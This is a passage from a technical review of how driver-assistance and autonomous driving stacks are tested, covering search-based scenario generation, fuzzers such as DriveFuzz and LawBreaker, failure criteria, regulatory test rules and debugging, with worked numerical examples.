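$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{ego} - v_{object}}$$

A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that is 27.8 metres from a stationary pedestrian has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the object ahead is a car moving at 30 km/h, the closing speed is 5.6 m/s and the time to collision is 5 seconds.

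Testers judge how dangerous a run was by its lowest time to collision, which is the time two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. This measure can be misleading when the vehicles travel at similar speeds. A car at 100 km/h that follows 10 metres behind another at 98 km/h has a time to collision of 18 seconds, but its driver would have almost no time to react if the car in front braked.

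### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Testers who choose scenarios by hand tend to find only the problems they already suspect. In search-based testing, a program runs some scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, varies them and repeats the process.

*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) tests PeVi, a camera system from the Luxembourg company IEE that warns drivers of pedestrians when visibility is poor. Five parameters define each scenario: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), the pedestrian's direction, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position. One simulation takes about two minutes, so testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take 139 days.

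The search needs fitness functions, which measure how close a scenario comes to what the testers are looking for. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tried to minimize three: the shortest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the shortest distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area, and the shortest time to collision.

The search starts with ten random scenarios and ranks them. One scenario beats another if none of its three numbers is higher and at least one is lower. Suppose that the pedestrian enters the warning area in three scenarios, so the second number is zero for all of them. Scenario A has a shortest distance of 1 metre and a lowest time to collision of 0.8 seconds, B has 3 metres and 1.5 seconds, and C has 2 metres and 0.5 seconds. A and C both beat B, but neither beats the other, so the search keeps both. It then mixes the parameters of the best scenarios, changes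 some of them slightly at random, and simulates the new scenarios.

To save time, the researchers added a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator. They trained small neural networks on 1,000 simulated scenarios to predict the three numbers, with a margin of error. The search skips simulating a new scenario if even an optimistic prediction would not rank it among the best. This reduced the average number of simulations per round from 10 to 7.9.

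A 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations, and the surrogate lets it skip about 20 more. It therefore takes about 50 searches to avoid as many simulations as the 1,000 used to train the surrogate. Over 40 runs, the search with the surrogate did better on average than the search without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, its worst run was much better than the worst run without the surrogate, which matters to a tester who has time for only one run. The search with the surrogate also clearly beat random testing after the first half hour.

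The search found scenarios that IEE's engineers had not found by hand, in which PeVi missed a pedestrian directly in front of the car or detected one very late. But the fitness functions do not measure PeVi's performance. The car and the pedestrian keep a constant speed and PeVi only gives warnings, so their three values are the same whether PeVi works or not. Testers therefore have to check how PeVi responds to the dangerous encounters that the search finds.

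### When does an emergency brake fail?

A system that brakes can change the outcome of an encounter, so its failures can directly guide the search for test scenarios. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an emergency brake from IEE. They added the road's shape, rain or snow, fog and visibility to the five parameters for the car and the pedestrian. A run counted as a failure if the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian in front of the car, but the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

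The search also used earlier results to find where failures occur. After every few rounds, it built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates failures from other scenarios, and then concentrated on the groups made up mostly of failures. In 15 runs of 24 hours each, this search produced 1,045 distinct scenarios, of which 731 were failures. An ordinary search produced 708, of which 411 were failures. These numbers don't show how often the brake would fail on the road, because both searches are designed to find failures.

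The trees also describe the failures for engineers. One group combines a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, a car faster than 36 km/h and a pedestrian slower than 6.1 km/h. Three engineers at IEE found such descriptions helpful for debugging and for choosing hardware. But this group includes combinations that no ordinary car could drive. Taking a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 60 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of almost twice gravity, far more than normal tyres can provide.

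The definition of failure also leaves out some serious crashes because it requires a detection. If the system never detects the pedestrian and the car hits the person at 80 km/h, the run does not count as a failure. The definition therefore suits a test of what happens after detection, but a test of the whole system also has to count missed detections.

Only one of SMIRK's two collisions would count as a failure if the definition used a limit of 30 km/h.

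Readers can make this comparison because SMIRK's developers published a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. The argument links the braking requirement to the limits for the image tests and then to the simulated scenarios. Most studies of driver assistance cover only one of these steps, so a reader can't tell whether the network's score was high enough for the car. In SMIRK's safety case, readers can easily see that the weak point is the lenient oracle used in the simulated scenarios.

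### When assistance functions interfere with one another

Driver-assistance functions that work well alone can fail when combined. For example, cruise control may command acceleration because the car in front is pulling away, while the pedestrian function commands braking because someone is stepping onto the road. Software called the integration component has to select which command reaches the brakes and the accelerator.

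Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, tested two versions of an IEE system that combines cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. Each function is responsible for at least one safety rule:

| Function | The system breaks the rule if |
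|---|---|
| Pedestrian protection | The car hits a pedestrian |
| Emergency braking | The car hits another car |
| Traffic-sign recognition | The car never slows below 5 km/h for a stop sign, or exceeds the speed limit by at least 10 km/h |
| Cruise control | The car does not keep the safe distance from the car in front |

The researchers counted an interaction failure only if the combined system broke a rule and the responsible function, running alone in the same scenario, did not. This is a good way to locate the cause, because it rules out faults within the function itself. However, some of the rules are lenient, such as one that allows a car to roll past a stop sign at 4 km/h.

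They compared three goals for the search. The first was branch coverage, which means running every alternative path through the integration component's decisions. The second was to break each safety rule on each path. The third was to do this while the integration component replaced the responsible function's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 runs:

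| Goal of the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Run every path | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Also break the safety rules | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Also replace a command with a less safe one | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches reached 100% branch coverage in every run, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed most of these failures. Branch coverage was no better a guide to failures here than neuron coverage is for a neural network. The comparison somewhat favours the third goal, because it counts only the kind of failure that the search with that goal looks for. IEE's engineers examined four of the failures, chosen at random, and confirmed that all four were real and came from interactions they had not known about. They also found ways to correct these failures.

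### Roads that make a car leave its lane

Tests of lane keeping usually vary the road. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes the standard arrangement: the search generates a road, the simulator records the car's path, and the fitness function is the largest distance between the car and the centre line. The run fails if this distance exceeds a threshold. The result can also depend on the simulator. One lane-keeping system in the study stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it on the same road in two others.

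The limit a study sets for leaving the lane has a large effect on how many failures it counts. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide touches the line when it is 0.85 metres off centre, is half outside the lane at 1.75 metres, and is completely outside at 2.65 metres. If it strays by 1.2 metres, it fails under the first limit and passes under the other two. Failure counts from studies with different limits are therefore not comparable.

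Researchers have compared road generators in a yearly tool competition. Each generator is meant to produce roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. The roads must be continuous, fit on the map and not cross themselves. They have no junctions, roundabouts or other traffic.

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, studied which of these roads cause failures. From more than 32,000 tests produced by three of the competition's generators, they took 6,122, and the car left its lane in half of those. They used instance space analysis, a method that selects the features most closely related to the outcome and places similar tests close together on a two-dimensional map. It reduced 200 features to ten, five describing the road and five the car's motion.

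Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the typical failure happens on a long straight followed by a sharp bend, because the car gains speed on the straight and then has to steer abruptly. Their correlations support only part of this. Failures were more common on short roads (a correlation of −0.71 with length) and on roads with few left turns (−0.59), which fits a road that is mostly straight. But failures had a correlation of −0.35 with the road's sharpest angle, so roads with sharper bends tended to have fewer failures. They also report that failures cluster at fairly high but not extreme angles, a pattern that a simple correlation could miss. Road length can't itself cause a car to leave its lane, so it is probably a proxy for some other property of the short roads.

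The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which tests would fail. The best one reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94, but it used data such as the car's steering, which are available only after the test has run. With road features alone, which are available beforehand and so can help a tester avoid unnecessary simulations, the score was 0.89 (91% precision and 87% recall).

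Even that precision would be lower in practice. The researchers used all of the roughly 3,060 failures in the collection, where only about one test in ten had failed. If the classifier had the same error rates on the full collection, about half of the roads it selects would cause a failure, which is still about five times the share in a random selection.

These results come from the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver, which receives the shape of the road directly rather than through a camera. They probably apply to other controllers that drive too fast into bends. But a camera-based system may fail on a gentle road because of a shadow or a worn lane marking, and these tests cannot detect such failures.

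### Official tests

Regulators test the complete car, with real sensors and brakes. Fernández Llorca (2025) describes the usual method. Robots operate the steering wheel and pedals. Dummy pedestrians, cyclists or cars move on low platforms that the car can drive over, and satellite and inertial sensors measure positions to within a centimetre.

Three sets of rules apply to emergency braking. UN Regulation 152 covers cars and vans in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, including EU countries. The US road-safety agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that buys new cars and gives them star ratings, introduced new protocols in 2026. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that both steer and control speed under the driver's supervision.

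| Rules | Speeds | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | Up to 60 km/h | No contact with a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, an impact at up to 35 km/h is allowed |
| FMVSS 127, as issued in 2024 | Up to 100 km/h towards a vehicle, up to 65 km/h towards a pedestrian | No contact, with pedestrian tests in daylight and in the dark |
| Euro NCAP | Depend on the scenario | No single limit; the car earns points |
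| UN Regulation 171 | Those for which the system is designed | Safe assistance within the system's limits, and warnings to an inattentive driver |

The same test run can pass or fail depending on the criteria. If a car brakes from 50 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 25 km/h, it fails the American standard, may still earn some points from Euro NCAP, and does not count as a failure in the 2018 study of IEE's emergency brake.

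The main weakness of official tests is that manufacturers know them in advance. Fernández Llorca warns that developers could tune a system to react to the standard dummies but not to pedestrians with different clothing or appearance. Conventional rules also set pass criteria for only a few test conditions. Newer rules set requirements for a range of conditions, and authorities can retest cars already on sale. This makes tuning harder, but someone still has to choose which conditions to test, and a search like those above could help with that choice.

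A search in simulation can try hundreds of encounters in a day but depends on simulated cameras and brakes, while a track test uses real ones but covers few situations. Searching in simulation and then repeating the worst scenarios on a track would combine the strengths of both, but none of the three studies by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this.

### Does the driver belong to the test?

Whether a test needs a driver depends on what the system does. An emergency brake can act alone, but a warning is only useful if the driver responds in time. Suppose PeVi gives its warning 2 seconds before a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit a pedestrian. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² after one second stops in time, but one who brakes half a second later hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. The study of PeVi evaluates only the warning, not the driver's response, so both cases would get the same result.

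Lane keeping at Level 2 also depends on the driver, who is supposed to correct the system's mistakes. At 108 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the road's direction drifts sideways by about half a metre per second. Starting from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it touches the line after about 1.6 seconds. An attentive driver may correct this in time, but one who looks at a phone for two seconds will not. Simulated lane-keeping tests leave the driver out, so they measure how often the system makes mistakes that a driver would have to correct, but not whether drivers correct them.

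The other studies in this section also leave the driver out of their tests. SMIRK's developers relied on the driver as a backup in their hazard analysis, but they did not test this assumption with people. Official tests use robots that follow a fixed program, so these tests don't measure how human drivers behave when they become bored or trust the system too much.

Fernández Llorca reports numerous crashes in which drivers had fallen asleep or deliberately let the car do more than its level of automation allowed. Aviation has a longer record of similar problems. The two main causes of accidents involving autopilots have been the interface between pilot and machine, and poor supervision or misuse by the pilot.

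UN Regulation 171 makes the driver part of the test to some extent, because it requires the system to monitor the driver's attention and give warnings. Testers can check this by having a person deliberately look away. To find out whether ordinary drivers respond soon enough, researchers have to observe them, for example by measuring how long they look away from the road and how quickly they take over after a warning. This observation needs to last weeks or months, since a driver who is alert on the first day may pay much less attention once the system has worked without fault for that long.

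## How are modular driving stacks tested, and what counts as a failure?

Researchers mostly test modular stacks in a simulator, using a program that searches for scenarios in which the stack fails. They usually count a collision as a failure, and some also count breaking traffic laws or stopping for no reason. The choice of criterion matters more for a full stack than for an emergency braking system, because a full stack drives the whole journey and can drive badly in many ways without hitting anything.

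### One search campaign on Autoware

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) tested Autoware in the CARLA simulator with a fuzzer, a program that looks for faults by giving a system a long series of altered inputs. Each input is a driving scenario.

The campaign starts from a seed scenario, which contains only a map, a start and a destination. The researchers made 40 seeds by randomly picking pairs of points that CARLA lists as reachable. In each cycle, the tool adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle. An added vehicle may obey every traffic rule, make a fixed series of lane changes, drive in a straight line regardless of traffic, or stand still. The tool then creates several variants of the scenario, for example by moving the new vehicle's starting point or thickening the fog.

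Each variant runs as a closed-loop test, with sensor data from CARLA. In every frame, the tool checks whether the car has hit something, exceeded the speed limit, left its lane, run a red light or stood still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. Any of these ends the run and counts as a failure.

If no variant fails, the tool has to decide which one came closest. It gives each run a driving quality score:

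$$score = -\left(n_{acc} + n_{brake} + n_{turn} + n_{over} + n_{under} + \frac{c}{d_{min}}\right)$$

The first five terms count the frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning, oversteer (the car turns more than the driver steers) and understeer (it turns less). The last term depends on *d<sub>min</sub>*, the shortest distance to any other road user, and on a weight *c* that the tester sets. The tool takes the variant with the lowest score into the next cycle and adds another vehicle, pedestrian or puddle. After a fixed number of cycles without a failure, the tool moves on to a new seed.

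The weight *c* can change which variant the search continues with. Suppose the car in variant A brakes hard for four frames but stays at least 2 metres from everyone, while in variant B it drives smoothly but passes half a metre from a pedestrian. With *c* = 1, A scores −4.5 and B scores −2, so the search continues with A. With *c* = 10, A scores −9 and B scores −20, so it continues with B.

For each failure, the tool saves all the messages that the modules exchanged. Kim and colleagues replayed these recordings and checked by hand whether the sensors, perception, planning and control had each worked correctly. One fault can cause a collision on one street and a lane departure on another, so they grouped failures with the same root cause and counted each group as one bug.

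The tests found 17 new bugs in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent, which is CARLA's built-in driver, and three in CARLA itself. Developers had confirmed ten of the 33 by publication. In one of the Autoware bugs, perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and planning treated the car as a point. This did no harm on a straight road, but when the car turned at a junction partly blocked by another vehicle, the edge of its bumper hit that vehicle. The crash happened only if the other vehicle stood within a particular 66-centimetre stretch. A test of either module alone could easily have missed the bug.

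Kim and colleagues also compared their tool with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier program that varies the speeds and lane changes of two other vehicles and looks for collisions between vehicles. They concluded that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 bugs they had found, including one that was already known. They based this count on reading AV-Fuzzer's code, not on running both tools on the same stack. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of bug AV-Fuzzer cannot detect, but not which tool finds more bugs in a given time.

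Computing time limits all such campaigns. Kim and colleagues ran four copies of the simulator and the stack in parallel on one server. Using Drivora, the shared test platform for CARLA, Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios tested in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of parallel simulators.

### Collisions, near misses and safe distances

A collision is the easiest failure to detect, because the simulator records every contact. In the DriveFuzz campaign, 25 of the 33 bugs caused a collision in at least one scenario. A tester who looked only for collisions would have missed the other eight, such as a fault that made Behavior Agent slow down too late when the speed limit dropped.

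Near misses are more frequent than collisions, which makes them useful for guiding a search. Counting them as failures requires a threshold, and a fixed distance works poorly because passing a parked car at half a metre is normal at walking pace but reckless at 100 km/h. Some testers instead calculate the braking needed to avoid a crash. If a car closes on another at 10 m/s from 20 metres away, it has to brake at 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is moderate. At 5 metres it would have to brake at 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage.

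Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, bases the safe distance on a worst case. A car that follows another must be able to stop without touching it even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

$$d_{safe} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

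Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still accelerate at *a*. After that, the rear car brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b<sub>f</sub>*.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 12.8 metres. A stack that follows at 30 metres fails with the first set of values and passes with the second. A failure count based on this rule is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports its braking values.

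### Traffic law as a formula

A car that runs every red light without hitting anyone passes a collision test. To detect such driving, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, translated Chinese traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at which time. One part of their rule for yellow lights, slightly simplified, is:

$$G\big((light = yellow \,\wedge\, 0 < distance \le 3.5) \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}(speed < 0.5)\big)$$

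*G* means "always" and *F* means "at some point". Whenever the light is yellow and the stop line is at most 3.5 metres ahead, the car must slow to below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

To guide the search, the tool turns each formula into a score that measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the score is the run's top speed minus 80, so a top speed of 85 scores 5 and a top speed of 70 scores −10. A score of zero or more counts as a violation, and the search creates new scenarios from the runs with the highest scores. For the yellow light, the score is the lowest speed within the three steps minus 0.5. A car that slows only to 2 km/h scores 1.5 and breaks the rule, while one that slows to 0.2 km/h scores −0.3 and does not.

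Writing the formula requires decisions that the law leaves open. The article says only that vehicles already past the stop line may continue when the light is yellow. Sun and colleagues chose the 3.5 metres and the three steps, and users can change both. With these values, the formula can count sensible driving as a violation. For example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop even with hard braking, so if the light turns yellow when the car is 3 metres from the line, the sensible choice is to drive on.

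Sun and colleagues found 60 rules about the car's behaviour. They could express 57 of them in their notation but test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. They could not test any of the 12 highway rules. Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 between them. In one test, Apollo had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog.

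A rule with several conditions can be broken in several ways. A car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, for example, can fail to stop for either. The tool listed 82 ways to break the 24 rules and searched for each one separately, which also limits duplicates. In runs of 420 tests, this guided search found about 23 of the 82 on average, only slightly more than the 20 found with randomly generated scenarios.

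The search also produced 77 scenarios with accidents for Apollo 5.0 and 96 for Apollo 6.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that version 6.0 drives more aggressively because it makes decisions with a deep-learning model. The accident counts are weak evidence for this, since a difference of 19 could easily be due to chance. The violations differ clearly in only one of the three scenarios, in which Apollo had to overtake slow and stationary vehicles. In that scenario, version 6.0 broke rules in 25 ways on average and version 5.0 in 16.

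None of these results cover Apollo's perception. Sun and colleagues followed the vendor's recommendation to give Apollo the true positions of all obstacles, because its perception module was still under development. Kim and colleagues ran Autoware with simulated sensors. Both studies describe their subject as a complete driving system, but only the Autoware tests could reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian.

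### Comfort and progress

Comfort measures are better for guiding a search than for deciding whether a run failed. Kim and colleagues count braking as hard at 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) or more. A car that brakes this hard to avoid hitting a child has done the right thing, but a comfort oracle would fail it. Hard braking on an empty road is a clear sign of a fault, so a comfort oracle must account for what was in front of the car.

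A test that checks only for safety can also miss a car that never moves, because such a car causes few collisions. Kim and colleagues found three of their bugs only because they checked whether the car was standing still. At the foot of a steep slope, Autoware mistook the flat road ahead for an obstacle and never moved again. Behavior Agent treated stop signs as red lights and waited for them to turn green. It also stopped indefinitely if another vehicle was standing on the pavement.

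A check for whether a car has stood still too long can miss one that keeps moving without making progress. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, Apollo needed to change lanes after a junction to reach its destination, but it chose an unusual route and kept driving in a loop. The car never stood still for long, so only a time limit for the whole journey or a measure of the remaining distance would have caught this.

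### Collisions that are not the stack's fault

A search that looks for collisions can easily find ones that another car caused. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected counts of these from several earlier studies:

| Source of the scenarios | Collisions examined | Not the fault of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
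| CARLA Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |

Different researchers made these judgements, probably by different standards, and the one about DriveFuzz came from TM-fuzzer's developers, who built a rival tool. Even so, a raw collision count is of little use for judging a stack until someone has examined who caused the collisions.

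Kim and colleagues tried to exclude unavoidable collisions by limiting other vehicles to about 32 km/h and pedestrians to about 10 km/h, and by making everyone start at least a few metres apart. These limits help, but they still allow some unavoidable collisions. For example, a parked van could hide a pedestrian until the pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path. At 10 km/h, the pedestrian enters that path 0.7 seconds later. If the car is then 10 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, no driver could stop in time.

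Four of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems involve reckless vehicles that hit the car from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues class these as missing features because neither system tried to accelerate or steer out of the way. A developer may well want to add one, but these crashes should not count the same as those in which Autoware drove into something.

Researchers assign responsibility for a collision in several ways. The most direct is to watch each recording, which is slow. Large language models can speed this up, though Li and colleagues note that the models' results sometimes differ from human judgement. Researchers can also check whether a second driving program or a solver can get through the same scenario safely. If it can, the collision was avoidable. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because a better driver might still have avoided the collision.

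Testers can also design the scenarios so that the question rarely comes up. In DoppelTest, another search tool, the stack under test drives every vehicle and all of them start from rest, so any collision between two vehicles involves the stack's own driving. But the tool still produces many duplicates. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, and only four of those were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect the car's decisions.

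Li and colleagues prefer scenarios in which the ego vehicle has to give way and everyone else obeys the rules. The ego vehicle is then responsible for any collision, as long as it had enough room to stop. This is a fair test, but it leaves out collisions that another driver causes and the ego vehicle could avoid. If another car runs a red light 60 metres ahead, its driver is at fault, but a careful driver would usually brake and avoid the crash. A tester who discards every collision that someone else caused will not notice a stack that fails to brake in such cases. Testers should record separately who caused the collision and whether the stack could have avoided it.

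Some failures come from the simulator or its connection to the stack. In one DriveFuzz run, Autoware steered further and further left, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the car crashed into a building. The simulator can also send its data late, which makes the stack react late and appear to be at fault. Kim and colleagues made Autoware run on the simulator's clock, so that it waits when the simulation is slow. Sun and colleagues repeated each failing test at least three times. This removes one-off glitches, but a delay that is the same in every run would produce the same false failure each time.

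### Does passing a hard test mean passing an easy one?

Many testers focus on the most dangerous scenarios and assume that a stack that handles these will also handle easier ones. Li and colleagues call a stack rational if this is true of it. They call it determinate if, whenever it can complete a manoeuvre from the beginning, it can also complete it from any point along the way. They argue that most test methods assume both properties and that most stacks lack them.

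To check this, they needed tests with a known order of difficulty. In a typical test, the ego vehicle approaches a junction where it has to give way. A second car approaches on the priority road at the speed limit, and a third stands still on the road beyond the junction. The ego vehicle can wait, or it can cross if two conditions hold:

$$T \le \frac{x_a}{v_{limit}} \qquad\qquad B \le x_f$$

*T* is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the paths meet, and *x<sub>a</sub>* is the approaching car's distance from that point. *B* is the distance the ego vehicle then needs to stop, and *x<sub>f</sub>* is the distance from that point to the stationary car.

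Suppose the ego vehicle is 12 metres from the meeting point, travels at 5 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s². It arrives after 1.8 seconds at 8.5 m/s. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the approaching car must be at least 25 metres away. If the ego vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², the stationary car must be at least 7.3 metres beyond the junction. Larger distances make the test easier. Waiting is always safe in this example because the ego vehicle can stop within 2.5 metres, so any crash is the stack's fault.

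Li and colleagues ran such tests on eight open systems at junctions, during merges and during lane changes. The first four systems in the table are modular, and the others are end-to-end models.

| System | Unsafe near the limit, junction with yield signs | Unsafe in an easier test after passing a harder one | Failed at every distance from at least one starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) | None |
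| Autoware | 61.2% | None | Lane change |
| CARLA's driver | 47.5% | None | Lane change, traffic lights |
| LGSVL's driver | 58.1% | None | Traffic lights |
| InterFuser | 65.5% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) | None |
| MILE | 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) | Lane change |
| Transfuser | 71.5% | 4.2% (merging) | Lane change, traffic lights |
| LMDrive | Not reported | 4.9% (merging) | Lane change, yield signs, traffic lights |

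The percentages are shares of test cases that the researchers deliberately chose near the limit, so they don't measure how often these systems would crash in ordinary traffic. The high values in the first column show that the systems often tried to cross when the gap was too small. This is a serious weakness, but a system that fails only the hardest tests still counts as rational under the definition.

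When merging, Apollo waited in 12.7% of cases even though conditions were good for going. All four end-to-end models were irrational in some way, but only one of the four modular stacks was. The evidence against rationality is therefore much stronger for end-to-end models than for modular stacks.

Determinacy was even rarer. All eight systems failed the check for acceleration, and only LGSVL's driver passed the one for braking. In one test, CARLA's driver started at 5 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres, accelerated across the junction and stopped safely behind the stationary car. When the researchers started a new test at the 2.7-metre point with a speed of 6.3 m/s, the driver accelerated less and hit the approaching car.

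Some of this may have a harmless cause. Apollo needs 26 metres more to stop when it starts braking at 27.5 m/s than when it reaches that speed while already braking from 30 m/s. A car at 27.5 m/s covers 26 metres in a little under one second, so a delay of that length before the brakes take full effect would explain the whole difference. Even so, testers can't assume that a car that stops successfully from 30 m/s will also do so from every lower speed.

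The best defence of search-based testing is that a search can find faults even if the stack isn't rational. Autoware misidentified the road as an obstacle, which is a fault whether or not it handles easier scenarios consistently. Rationality matters when a tester wants to conclude from a series of passes that the stack is safe, but a search for failures cannot justify that conclusion anyway. A search can also cover situations that Li and colleagues' method leaves out. Their tests involve one conflict between two cars and one stationary car ahead, so they would not have revealed the fault on the slope.

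Irrational behaviour makes searching for failures harder. Most searches change or combine dangerous scenarios to find similar but more dangerous ones, and this works less well if failures are scattered among easy scenarios. Testers can spend part of their time on ordinary scenarios. They can also repeat a scenario with changes that should not affect the result. Li and colleagues report that rotating the whole scene on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged, can turn a pass into a failure.

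### From the crash to the faulty module

After a test fails, developers have to find the cause, but there is little research on how to do this. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) searched for work published from January 2015 to February 2025 and screened the 2,000 most relevant of 6,641 results. Only 15 papers addressed debugging itself, and two of those were studies of past bugs.

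Standard debugging methods don't work well on a driving stack. In ordinary software, developers can compare which parts of the code run in passing and failing tests. In a driving stack, nearly all modules run in every test, often thousands of times, so the comparison shows hardly any difference. The program also keeps running after an error, so a small mistake in perception may lead to a bad plan a second later and a collision several seconds after that.

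Developers can begin by simplifying the scenario. Shaw and colleagues describe a method by Arcaini and colleagues in which a program removes one of the other vehicles and repeats the test. If the failure still occurs, the vehicle stays out, and the process continues until only the vehicles needed to reproduce the failure remain. The ACAV tool instead shortens the recording by cutting frames that have no bearing on the accident.

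The next step is to find the module that caused the failure, which Wan and colleagues do with simulated what-if experiments on each module's output. Suppose a car hits a cyclist. If the crash disappears when the tester replaces the output of perception with the cyclist's true position, perception is the likely cause. If the car still crashes, the tester looks at planning and control. Wan and colleagues then narrow the search to a single message. Within the suspect module, developers can go back to comparing which lines of code run in good and bad cases.

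Sometimes there is no single faulty module. In the Autoware bug with the bumper, the developers could have corrected the distance in perception or made planning allow for the size of the car. In a what-if experiment, a tester could attribute the bug to either module, depending on which output they replaced first.

Shaw and colleagues summarise a study by Garcia and colleagues (2020), who examined the development records of Apollo and Autoware. Failures were concentrated in the planning module, and many came from wrong settings or wrongly implemented algorithms. The average repair changed 104 lines of code. Developers have since rewritten much of this software, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but DriveFuzz's results fit the same pattern. Planning accounted for 17 of the 30 bugs it found in the two driving systems. Of the 17 bugs in Autoware, Kim and colleagues attributed 14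 to errors of logic, two to missing features and one to a wrong setting. They attributed none to a badly trained network, although simulated images may not be the best way to find such faults.

A developer who tested only Autoware's neural networks would probably have missed most of these bugs. Developers can often fix bugs like these directly in the code, without retraining a network.

A few researchers have tried to automate the repair. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, who had found that driver-assistance functions can interfere with one another, later developed a program that rearranges the rules for choosing between the functions' commands until the failures disappear. Such a program may fit the repair too closely to the failing scenarios and cause new faults elsewhere. Developers can check for this by testing the repaired system on scenarios the program did not use, much as they test a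 neural network on images it was not trained on.

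## What changes when one learned model does the driving?

With an end-to-end model, testers can still judge how the car drives, but they can no longer check most parts of the system separately or easily find out why it fails. Most of the evidence has to come from closed-loop tests of the whole model.

### What testers lose

In a modular system, testers can find faults like Autoware's bumper bug at the interfaces between modules, for example in the list of objects that perception passes to planning. An end-to-end model lacks these interfaces. Its layers pass each other long lists of numbers, and no specification defines what these should be.

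Testers also can no longer set requirements for single modules. SMIRK used a separate network to detect pedestrians, so its developers could limit the share of pedestrians that network missed. With a pure end-to-end model, testers can only require that the car stops for the pedestrian. This requirement is closer to what matters on the road, but checking it takes a whole simulated encounter instead of one labelled image.

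Finding a fault is also harder. What-if experiments trace a crash to one module by replacing that module's output, but a pure end-to-end model has no module outputs to replace. If the car hits a cyclist, the tester can remove the cyclist from the scene and see whether the steering changes. This shows whether the model reacts to cyclists, but not which part of it to repair.

### Some end-to-end models still show their work

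Many current end-to-end models expose outputs that testers can score much as they score a separate detector. Guan and colleagues call a model end-to-end if its developers train it towards the final driving task, even if it has recognisable parts. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks objects, draws a map, and predicts where other road users will go and which areas they will occupy. VAD represents the scene with simple geometric elements, and TCP outputs both a path and control commands.

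A correct intermediate output doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD does well at perception and prediction but makes little use of the results when it plans. UniAD could therefore detect a pedestrian and still plan a path through them. A tester could check for this by deleting the pedestrian from the intermediate data and seeing whether the path changes.

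### The CARLA driving score

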